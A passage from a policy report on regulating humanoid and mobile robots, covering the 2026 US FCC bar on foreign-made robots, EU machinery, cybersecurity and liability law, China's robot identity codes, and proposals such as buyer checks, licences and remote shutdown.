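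That is a strong argument for delay, but one company can't achieve much delay alone. If the next open developer is four months behind, withholding a model delays open access to its abilities by about four months. A longer delay would need an agreement that includes the Chinese laboratories, and no such agreement exists. The case for seeking one is strongest where a single use could kill thousands and the defences take years to build, as with biological weapons. One misused humanoid would do far less harm, and the abilities it needs are modest enough that open models will probably have them soon.

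A second buffer is that robots have to be manufactured. A model can reach every country in a day, but humanoids are still rare, and few belong to households. Cities could use the next few years to decide when doors should open for an unaccompanied robot and how guards and police should respond to one. Drones and other machines that people already own in large numbers have no such delay, because running a better model on them may take only a download and a slightly larger computer.

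## The United States bar on new foreign-made robots

While humanoids are still rare, a government can also limit which models shops may sell. On 28 July 2026 the United States stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots unless the Pentagon grants an exception. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages the radio spectrum and previously had little to do with robots, enforces the bar.

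### How a radio regulator came to control robot sales

Almost every electronic product gives off radio waves, either on purpose, as a phone does, or as a by-product of its circuits. Before anyone may import, advertise or sell most such products in the United States, the manufacturer has to show that the design won't interfere with other equipment. This is called equipment authorisation. For a robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, it works roughly like this:

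1. An accredited laboratory measures the radio emissions of a sample.
2. The company sends the results to a certification body recognised by the FCC, and certifies that the robot is not on the FCC's Covered List.
3. If the body approves the model, it receives an FCC identification number, and the company can sell as many units as it likes.

The Covered List contains equipment that security officials consider an unacceptable risk to the country, and nothing on it can receive a new authorisation. The law requires the FCC to add equipment when Congress, a security agency or a group of agencies convened by the White House makes a formal finding of such a risk, so the FCC doesn't judge the risk itself.

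The first entries, in 2021, named companies such as Huawei and Hikvision. Since December 2025, officials have listed whole categories of foreign products, according to the FCC's July notice (2026). They soon narrowed two of these listings, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes.

| Date listed | Products | What counts as foreign | Later exceptions |
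|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | Drones and their critical parts | Not defined at first | Toy drones; until 2028, drones on a military-approved list or with enough American content |
| 23 March 2026 | Home routers | Any major stage of production abroad, including design | Waivers for AT&T and Verizon |
| 28 July 2026 | Power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid | Failing a domestic-content test | Inverters eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit |
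| 28 July 2026 | Mobile robots | Failing the same test | A waiver for Intel |

Equipment authorisation is a chokepoint created by law, so it doesn't depend on a scarce part or a dominant company. If 200 companies make humanoids, all 200 need authorisation to sell them openly in the United States. But the check applies once to each model and doesn't cover buyers.

### Which robots it covers

Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the definition. A machine is an "advanced robotic device" only if it meets every one of these conditions:

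- **Movement.** It can move or navigate on the ground.
- **Distance.** It operates away from a human operator, using commands, sensor data or both.
- **Weight.** It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- **Sensor.** It has a sensor that can perceive its surroundings.
- **Connectivity.** It has a wired or wireless connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, which is slow by modern standards.
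- **Software.** It runs software, on board or remotely, that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation. AI model weights count.

The definition excludes internet-connected cars, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices such as surgical robots and powered wheelchairs, and fixed arms for industrial or medical use. It therefore covers a robot that carries boxes around a factory but not a welding arm bolted to the floor.

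The bar can also cover robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* (2026) notes that a vacuum cleaner under the weight limit may exceed it once its dock is counted. Officials meant to include household robots. They cited a 2026 flaw that exposed camera feeds and indoor maps from thousands of these robots, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

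### How much of a robot must be American

A robot counts as foreign unless it passes a test from the Buy American rules for government purchasing. It must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65 per cent of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75 per cent in 2029.

Suppose a company in Ohio assembles a humanoid from parts that cost $20,000. It imports the actuators for $8,000, which is at the low end of their usual share of the cost, and buys everything else from American suppliers:

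American share = ($20,000 − $8,000) ÷ $20,000 = 60 per cent

The robot fails, even though only one kind of part is foreign. For it to pass, the company would have to keep its foreign parts below $7,000, or below $5,000 from 2029. Buying the actuators from Japan or Germany would not help, because parts from allies also count as foreign, according to Sidley.

An exception in the purchasing rules may matter more than the percentages. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) and Morrison Foerster both state that the component test is generally waived for commercial off-the-shelf goods. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* explains that a mass-market robot would then only have to be manufactured in the United States. The Ohio company could therefore use imported actuators after all.

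It is unclear how a new robot would qualify for the off-the-shelf exception, because the purchasing rules define off-the-shelf goods partly as goods already sold in substantial quantities, and nobody can sell a new model in the United States before it is authorised. If officials apply the exception generously, the content test will restrict specialised robots but have little effect on commodity ones.

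The owner's nationality doesn't matter under either version, so an American company that builds its robots in Mexico fails the test, and a Chinese company could pass it with a factory in Texas.

### Asking the Department of War for an exception

A company whose robot is barred can apply for a conditional approval from the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. For drones, routers and inverters, the Department of Homeland Security can also grant one. Applications for robots are due by 1 January 2028.

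The applicant must identify every owner of at least 5 per cent of the company, list the robot's parts and where each comes from, and say who supplies its software updates. It must also submit a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States, including how many people it will hire, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest. A company official then reports on progress every quarter. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the department has no deadline for its decision and that the guidance does not describe an appeal process.

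Because of the exceptions, the ban on foreign robots will probably work more like a ban on Chinese ones. Morrison Foerster finds that approvals in the other categories have gone largely to companies from the United States and allied countries. The firm considers an application very unlikely to succeed if the supply chain relies heavily on China, no matter what the company promises to build in America.

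### What remains legal

Under the rule, people can keep the robots they own, and shops can still import and sell any model authorised before 28 July, according to an FCC fact sheet. The rule doesn't stop federal agencies from buying new foreign models, although other purchasing rules may. Companies can also sell foreign actuators, batteries and sensors separately. FCC rules have long let hobbyists build a few devices for their own use without authorisation, so home-built robots are mostly unaffected too.

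Ma reports that three days after the listing, Unitree told investors that its future models might be shut out of the American market but its main existing products were still authorised. The immediate effect on someone who wants a cheap humanoid is therefore small.

The bar's effect will grow as the authorised models age. A manufacturer that changes a robot's hardware, perhaps because a supplier has stopped making a camera, may need a new or amended authorisation that it can no longer get. Intel ran into this problem with its chipmaking robots and asked for a waiver because it feared they would not receive equipment updates (Hess, *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*, 2026). On 22 October the FCC granted a one-year waiver to prevent "potential disruptions in the availability of domestic semiconductor manufacturing services" (Reuters, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made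 robotic devices*, 2026). The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* describes it as the first waiver for hardware changes to an already authorised robot.

According to the FCC's order, AT&T had won a similar one-year waiver for its routers by arguing that its customers might otherwise lose broadband. Both companies could point to a service that the country needs, which would be harder for a university laboratory with six robot dogs.

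Existing authorisations may not last, either. In October 2025 the FCC adopted an order that lets it stop imports and sales of listed equipment it has already authorised (Mondaq, *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List*). In July 2026 it proposed doing this for some foreign drones that it calls "military-grade" (Pillsbury, 2026) and asked for public comment (Edwards, 2026, *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban*). A similar step for robots would close the largest gap in the rule, but it would not remove robots that people already own.

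Since 13 October the FCC has also refused to authorise certain equipment that contains processing chips from companies named on the Covered List. It soon barred two products because they used chips from a Huawei subsidiary. This restriction doesn't cover most robot parts, because the robot listing names no companies.

### Updates as a repair and a risk

The Covered List nearly stopped robot owners from getting security fixes. A rule that took effect in December 2025 excluded listed equipment from the procedure that lets companies modify the hardware or software of authorised products. Under that rule, listing foreign robots would have made it illegal for manufacturers to send even a security patch to models Americans already owned.

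The FCC waived this prohibition on the day it listed the robots. FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows, until at least 1 January 2029, software updates that protect consumers or keep a robot working. Drone owners had waited a month for the same relief, which was originally due to end in January 2027. FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) moved that date to 2029, and the office promised to recommend a permanent rule. Without such a rule, someone who bought an authorised robot in December 2028 could lose access to patches within weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026), blocking updates could make devices already in use less secure over time.

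The waiver is sensible, but it leaves open the channel that worried the security agencies. They warned that foreign actors could spy on Americans through networked robots or take control of the robots remotely. The agencies' evidence, as Squire Patton Boggs describes it, includes a flaw that matches UniPwn, the Unitree weakness disclosed in 2025. A bar on new models does not repair the models already on sale with that flaw, which only an update can fix.

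### Who gains and who loses

American robot makers welcomed the decision. Evan Beard, who runs the industrial-robot company Standard Bots and had lobbied for such a measure, called it one of the strongest technology-security actions in modern American history (Demaitre, 2026, *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*). His company competes with foreign suppliers, so he has a stake in the decision.

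Independent analysts were more doubtful. Georg Stieler, a robotics adviser, told Demaitre that researchers and start-ups would lose access to future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones existed. They can still buy the current models. Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis expected little short-term harm to Chinese humanoid companies, because most had not yet entered the American market. Scriven thought the rule could do more harm to American firms that had planned to manufacture abroad.

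China criticised the ban as harmful to its interests, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *FCC Bans Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Security Concerns* (2026). Stieler warned that China's dominance in magnets gave it a way to retaliate. The following month Beijing tightened its review of drone parts bound for the United States, but the dispute over drones had begun earlier, so the robot ban may not have been the cause.

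A company would have difficulty overturning the listing in court. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the FCC had to make the listing once it received the security finding, and that a challenger would also have to contend with the fact that the finding concerns national security. The company's strongest argument might be that nearly all the evidence concerns China while the rule covers every foreign country. Even so, the firm advises companies to focus on applying for approval instead.

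### Foreign control, factories and misuse

Officials gave two reasons for the listing, and each supports a different rule. If the danger is that a foreign government could take control of robots, the rule should depend on who writes the software and runs the servers. The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars is more like this because it applies to products with links to China or Russia. Under the robot rule, a Chinese company with a Texas factory could avoid the listing and still send updates from Hangzhou, while a Japanese robot with no connection to China needs approval.

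Defenders of the bar can reply that companies can easily disguise who owns them, as the Megaspeed case showed for AI chips, but can't as easily fake a factory. This argument is fair for the requirement to manufacture in America but weaker for the component test, because many companies don't know where their own chips come from.

The rule makes more sense as industrial policy. The content threshold, the hiring plans and the quarterly reports all push companies to build factories in the United States, though this may not work. Stieler notes that after years of restrictions on Chinese drones, the United States still has no competitive mass-market maker of consumer drones, and that Skydio left the consumer market in 2023.

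Preventing misuse by owners is a third possible aim, and the rule does almost nothing for it:

| Robot | Can a company start or continue selling it in the United States? |
|---|---|
| New American-made humanoid whose owner can replace all the software | Yes |
| New Japanese humanoid with locked software and weak motors | Only with an approval |
| Chinese humanoid authorised before 28 July, with direct access to its joints | Yes |
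| New Chinese robot vacuum cleaner weighing three kilograms | Only with an approval |
| New foreign robot that is strong but has no network connection | Yes, because it falls outside the definition |

The definition doesn't mention strength, speed or what an owner can change, and applicants for approval aren't asked about them either. Once cheap foreign models disappear, hostile owners might pay more and some might give up, but an American robot with the same abilities would be just as useful to them.

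### When the FCC asked for locked routers

The FCC can use the same authorisation process to restrict what owners do with a product. It tried this with home routers in 2015, and the attempt shows how much power the agency has and how easily a narrow rule can have wider effects.

Some routers had interfered with the radar that airports use to detect dangerous winds, because their settings let them transmit on the wrong frequencies. In March 2015 the FCC issued guidance for routers using part of the 5-gigahertz band. The agency asked manufacturers to explain how they prevented owners from installing other software, citing DD-WRT, a popular free replacement, as an example. Engineers and hobbyists protested that the FCC was banning open software. In November the FCC rewrote the guidance to ask only about changes to the radio, and said it had never intended a general ban.

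But on many routers the same software ran the radio and everything else, so the cheapest way to protect the radio was to lock all of it. TP-Link, one of the largest router makers, did this on its American models in 2016. Owners could no longer add features or build experimental networks, and they lost a way to fix security flaws after TP-Link stopped supporting a model.

That August, TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle an FCC case over routers that could transmit above their authorised power. TP-Link itself had provided the setting that allowed this, so locking out other software would not have prevented it. The settlement also required TP-Link to work with open-source developers and chip makers on letting owners install their own software again. Linksys had already found a narrower solution for some of its routers, storing the radio limits separately so that owners could replace the rest of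 the software without changing those limits.

A regulator could ask robot makers the same question the FCC asked in 2015, and refuse to authorise any new model whose owner could remove its limits on speed or force. Unlike the 2026 listing, this rule would also apply to American robots. The FCC would probably need new powers from Congress, because its authority concerns radio and the strength of a robot's grip doesn't affect interference. The Linksys approach suggests that a maker could lock a small safety controller and leave the AI model and most other software open, although the lock would still restrict researchers who need direct control of the joints.

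A complete lock would also work against the aim of keeping foreign governments out, because a university could no longer replace a Chinese robot's software with its own.

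## Safety law, registration and proposed limits for robots

The American bar on foreign robots applies regardless of how strong a robot is or what its owner can change. Safety law ordinarily covers both. The European Union's new machinery law does so, and China is writing standards for humanoids. RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* has the fullest list of limits designed for robots.

### RAND's pyramid

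Vermeer and colleagues arrange their proposals in a pyramid with three layers. The bottom layer is safe design. For example, a robot that can no longer do its job should go to a corner of the room and wait for someone to collect it. The middle layer is security against hacking and physical tampering. The top layer is law and regulation, including manufacturer liability, compulsory standards, rules on use and bans.

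They also borrow cybersecurity's principle of least functionality. A robot should have only the parts its job requires, and its maker should have to justify anything extra. A robot that checks stock on shelves would have no hands. Humanoids fit this principle badly because people want them for their ability to do many jobs.

The rules would be stricter in more sensitive places. A robot vacuum cleaner would need little regulation in a home, might need more on a military base, and could not enter the Oval Office. Vermeer and colleagues would ban civilian robots that combine weapons, general physical skills and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They suggest careful regulation or bans in sensitive places for unarmed robots that have mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run AGI.

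### What each limit would stop

Most of these measures work better against a hijacker than against a hostile owner:

| Proposed measure | Against a hijacker | Against a hostile owner |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed, reach and force | Help if the hijacker can't change them | Last only if the motors themselves are weak |
| Updates only by cable, at an authorised charging station | Prevent infection by a false wireless update | Do little, because the owner can replace the software or computer |
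| Wireless commands only from authorised, encrypted sources | Very useful if the maker does it well | Do nothing, because the owner is authorised |
| Keep-away signals around sensitive sites | Work while the receiver does | Fail if the owner disables the receiver |
| Remote safe shutdown | Could stop many hijacked robots at once | Fails in the same way |
| A beacon giving location and status | Shows that a robot is out of place | A missing signal may alert a guard |
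| No AGI in the software that controls the robot | Leaves the hijacker with a less capable machine | The owner can install another model |
| Bans on some combinations of mobility, dexterity and onboard AI | Leave fewer powerful robots to hijack | Make such robots harder to buy, but not to build |

Remote shutdown involves the same trade-off as Unitree's servers, because whoever steals the shutdown key can stop every robot that obeys it. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a humanoid that loses power falls over and a drone may land on someone. Vermeer and colleagues therefore want a shutdown procedure that prioritizes avoiding people, then avoiding critical infrastructure, then reaching a safe place.

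An owner could get around the limit on onboard computing by using a nearby desktop computer, just as with controls on robot chips. There is no agreed test that inspectors could use to enforce the ban on AGI, and a model well short of AGI could still guide a robot through a building.

Vermeer and colleagues doubt that inspectors could keep up with so many robots, and they see other problems with a ban. They argue that people must first agree a ban is worth its drawbacks, and they find few if any broad restrictions that would not harm economic competitiveness. Malicious builders would ignore a ban, while law-abiding companies might design products that met its wording but defeated its purpose. Vermeer and colleagues still want a dedicated authority, and point to aviation and finance, where specialised regulators have managed similar risks.

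### Europe's rule for people who modify machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 law and applies from 20 January 2027, the date Liu (2026) gives in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* after checking the amended EU texts. The regulation covers most robots sold in the EU, but not drones or self-driving cars, and deals with hazards ranging from unsafe materials to faulty emergency stops.

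Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, although Perlo and colleagues describe outside testers as checking machines for compliance. An independent body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. For example, a learned vision system that detects when a person is close enough that a robot must slow down needs outside assessment if it counts as self-evolving. A robot that uses a simple fixed limiter instead may avoid that assessment, even if a large AI model chooses its movements. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions simple, which is probably good. But lawyers could argue for years over whether a model that stops learning before sale is self-evolving.

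The regulation also applies to people who change a machine after sale. A physical or software change is a "substantial modification" if:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk;
- dealing with that risk requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

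Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. They must assess the risks, prepare the technical documents and declare that the machine complies. These duties might fall on a warehouse company that replaced a humanoid's walking software to make it faster, or on a workshop that unlocked robots for customers.

However, the regulation exempts non-professionals who modify a machine for their own use. This is reasonable for hobbyists, who can't be expected to produce a manufacturer's paperwork, but it also covers a hostile owner working at home. Manufacturers might also weaken the rule by selling robots designed to be modified. Unitree sells the G1 EDU so that buyers can write their own control software, and a company that wrote its own could argue that Unitree had foreseen the change.

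The regulation is more useful for investigating an incident. Machines must record changes to their safety software, and the record of each new version must remain available for five years. Data on their safety-related decisions must be kept for a year. A manufacturer that does this also satisfies the EU's AI Act, which requires at least six months, although Perlo and colleagues say the two laws contradict each other.

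Their doubts about testing are more serious. The regulation forbids a machine with self-evolving behaviour to act outside "its defined task and movement space", but that space is hard to define for a humanoid that can follow almost any instruction. They also think it unrealistic to expect laboratories that test locks and materials to assess AI. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI might help, but according to Liu, under the 2026 amendments they will not apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety law until 2 August 2028.

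Researchers have begun to propose suitable tests. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring seven things, including how quickly a robot accepts a human override and whether its limits still work after an update. One test is whether a robot that can open a restricted door does so without permission. Passing would be good evidence about the robot as sold, but not about the robot after its owner replaces the software.

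### Security updates as a legal duty

The Machinery Regulation is mainly about physical safety. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers security flaws in nearly all products that connect to a network or another device, so it applies to most robots. Under the law as adopted in 2024, its main requirements start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then:

- sell products without known exploitable flaws;
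- fix new flaws without delay;
- provide security updates for at least five years, unless people will normally use the product for less time;
- where suitable, install those updates automatically unless the owner opts out.

A duty to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting began earlier, on 11 September 2026. The manufacturer must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Unlike most rules for robots, this duty also covers products sold before the law took effect. Unitree took more than four months to announce fixes for the UniPwn flaw after researchers first contacted it. From December 2027, a company that delays like this can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the act would not have guaranteed a faster repair in 2025.

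The act protects owners against hijackers but does little to restrain the owners themselves. Owners can decline updates, and someone who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer under the act only if they then supply it to others. The act also partly conflicts with RAND's proposal for updates by cable, because a robot that updates only at an authorised station may stay vulnerable for longer if its owner rarely takes it there.

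### Who pays when a modified robot hurts someone

A new EU directive requires member states to apply its rules on defective products, including software, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A business that substantially modifies a robot outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others can be liable as its manufacturer. An injured person could then claim compensation without proving that the business was careless.

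Perlo and colleagues describe two approaches to liability from self-driving cars. In Germany, the "keeper" of a highly automated car, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries. In Britain, a 2024 law makes an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, responsible while the car drives itself. Perlo and colleagues object that holding the keeper liable overlooks the companies that built and updated the machine.

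*汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）* (2026), the law firm Han Kun's guide for Chinese robot companies, recommends a more precise test, which assigns responsibility according to who chose the AI model, who set the robot's permissions and who could update or stop it remotely. For a commodity robot, the responsible party would often be the manufacturer on the day of sale and the owner a month later. Applying this test requires the kind of change log that the Machinery Regulation requires.

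Liability works best on people with money and a reputation to lose. A company that hires out robots will check them more carefully if it has to pay for injuries, but liability does little to deter someone planning an attack, who has already accepted the risk of a much worse penalty.

### China's standards and identity codes

On 28 February 2026, China published its first standards system for humanoids, which is a plan for writing standards rather than a set of finished rules. According to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, it covers six areas, from components to safety and ethics, and came with an initial list of 52 standards. In August the industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

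The most developed part is an identity scheme, which a committee under the ministry launched on 22 May, according to Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026). Each robot gets a code of 29 characters. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains what they mean:

| Characters | What they identify |
|---|---|
| First 2 | Country of origin |
| Next 4 | Manufacturer |
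| Next 6 | Model and technical specifications |
| Last 17 | The individual robot |

The code doesn't identify the owner, so it is more like a car's chassis number than a number plate. The platform behind the code also records a robot's maintenance, working environment, joint wear and battery condition, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*.

Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026) reports that every humanoid sold or used in China must be on file, and that its code must never change. Under the standard, a repairer who replaces a key part also needs authorisation, and must link the new part to the robot's code and test the robot again. The head of the standards committee gave liability as one reason for the scheme, because without reliable data nobody can tell whether a faulty robot or a careless user caused an accident.

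By early June the platform had given codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies, including all of Unitree's. This coverage is impressive for a new scheme, but its legal force is weaker than the word "must" suggests. According to Guangming Daily, mandatory standards were still being prepared at that point, and the only existing ones were group standards, which industry bodies issue and companies generally adopt by choice. At least one of the six national humanoid standards approved by October also appears to be only a recommendation, since *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (Gasgoo, 2026) lists it with a "GB/T" label.

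An identity code would help a manufacturer find every robot with a dangerous fault, and could help police trace an abandoned robot to the shop that sold it. It would not stop a hijacker, and a hostile owner could remove the label or build a robot without one, although an uncoded robot might attract attention. If the platform collects live data from every humanoid in the country, anyone who breaks into it could learn where the robots work and which have weaknesses. Independent repairers also have reason to worry, because whoever grants authorisation decides who can fix a robot.

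Around the start of December, China's science ministry released ethics guidelines that call for ways to take over, suspend or stop a robot when necessary (Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026)). At about the same time, the industry ministry proposed limiting "excessive emotional companionship" and requiring consent before intimate contact (The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026)). Modern Robotics' *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) describes the industry ministry's draft as mandatory. One of China's first binding rules for humanoids may therefore concern emotional dependence, while recommendations still govern much of their engineering.

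### Checking who buys a robot

A know-your-customer rule would add the owner's name to the record. It is practical while most buyers are universities and companies. If IDC's forecast is right, sellers will ship 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030, perhaps many of them to households.

The main obstacle to checking buyers is probably deciding whom to refuse, rather than the cost. If each check cost $20 and each buyer took one robot, checking about 750,000 buyers would cost $15 million a year, and $20 is less than half a per cent of the price of even a $4,900 robot. Suppose one buyer in 100,000 plans serious harm, and the check catches half of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest buyers. Each year it would stop about four dangerous people and flag about 7,500 harmless ones. These rates are guesses, but any realistic figures would give a similar imbalance, because very few buyers are dangerous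 and many of those have no criminal record.

Resale creates a second gap, because the shop checks only the first owner. If each robot lasts ten years and is resold twice at even intervals, then once sales levelled off, about two-thirds of working robots would belong to someone the shop had never checked. A government could require private sellers to report each transfer, as many do for cars, but a seller who wants to avoid the paperwork can leave the sale unreported.

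Checks make more sense for unusually strong robots and for large orders. Few households need a humanoid that can lift 100 kilograms, and it is reasonable to question a private buyer who wants fifty.

### Licences for people, places and uses

Car law sets separate rules for the driver, the vehicle and the road, and adds further requirements for heavy lorries and dangerous loads. It doesn't rely on the dealer to judge a buyer's intentions. Robots could have a similar system, but some parts of it would work better than others.

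Licensing robot operators would mainly reduce carelessness. The EU already makes pilots of autonomous and other high-risk drones pass theory and practical courses, according to Perlo and colleagues, though aviation authorities often accept a pilot's own declaration that a flight poses little danger. Police can check drivers because driving happens on public roads, but they can't see who is operating a robot in a kitchen. Requiring a licence to use a robot at home would also burden millions of people for little benefit.

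Licences for public places are easier to enforce. A city could require any robot on a pavement to display a number and have a named, insured operator. Police could then stop an unmarked robot without proving what its owner intended, which would let them act before a hostile owner attacks. The rule would also avoid restricting robots in homes and laboratories. But it would not cover a robot that never leaves the building where it does harm, so offices and hospitals would need their own entry rules.

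In August 2026 the supervisors of San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, unanimously approved a resolution to regulate commercial humanoids, with permits and an emergency kill switch among the requirements (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026)). A permit for commercial use applies to businesses that officials can find and inspect, but not to private owners.

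Licences for dangerous uses would be narrower still. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justify the extreme risk. This rule would affect few honest owners, and regulators can enforce much of it through the companies that handle those materials.

### How much an early rule would reach

A rule's start date matters a lot if robot sales grow quickly. For example, if companies shipped 15,000 humanoids in 2025 and shipments doubled every year, they would ship 480,000 in 2030 and a total of 945,000 from 2025 through 2030.

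| Rule applies from 1 January | Humanoids shipped earlier, since 2025 | Share of all those shipped from 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 45,000 | 5% |
| 2028 | 105,000 | 11% |
| 2029 | 225,000 | 24% |
| 2030 | 465,000 | 49% |

The doubling is an assumption, and shipments in 2026 have already exceeded it, with more than 38,000 in nine months. But the first two years would still account for about 5 per cent of the total if shipments reached 55,000 in 2026 and then grew steadily to IDC's 750,000 in 2030. If shipments instead levelled off at 50,000 a year from 2026, the share would be about a quarter, and waiting would matter less.

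A rule's effect depends on when it starts to apply, which can be years after lawmakers pass it. The EU adopted the Machinery Regulation in June 2023, three and a half years before it applies. With the same delay, a robot law passed on the first day of 2027 would start to apply in mid-2030 and miss well over half of the robots in the example.

Starting early helps most against accidents and mass hijacking, where the harm depends on how many robots share a weakness. It helps less against a lone attacker, who could still buy one of the 45,000 older robots or modify a newer one.

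### The risk of acting too early

Governments often find a technology easiest to shape before they know what harm it will do, and much harder afterwards. Liu applies this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, to robots. A detailed rule written in 2027 might assume that household robots have two legs and a battery in the chest. If wheeled robots later proved safer, manufacturers would still have to meet requirements written for legged ones.

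Early rules may also favour the companies that help write them. The founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AgiBot are vice-chairs of China's humanoid standards committee, according to Global Times' *中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉* (2026). Modern Robotics reports that both companies and UBTECH helped draft the ethics rules. There is good reason to include these companies, because their engineers know the machines better than officials do, but the companies could steer a standard towards parts and methods they already use.

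Testing costs add to this advantage. *美国封了中国机器人，却放过了车间里的机械臂* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says without giving a source that full European certification for an industrial robot takes eight months and costs more than a million yuan (about $150,000). At $150,000, certification adds $30 per robot for a company that sells 5,000, but $3,000 per robot for a start-up that sells 50, which is more than half the price of Unitree's R1.

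Regulators can reduce both risks by setting limits on what a robot does instead of how it is built. A maximum force on contact with a person, or a maximum time to obey a stop command, would apply equally to robots with legs and robots with wheels. Officials could revise the limits as evidence came in, and charge small manufacturers less for testing. Requiring identity codes early is also fairly safe, because the codes don't favour any design and would be much harder to add to hundreds of thousands of robots after sale.
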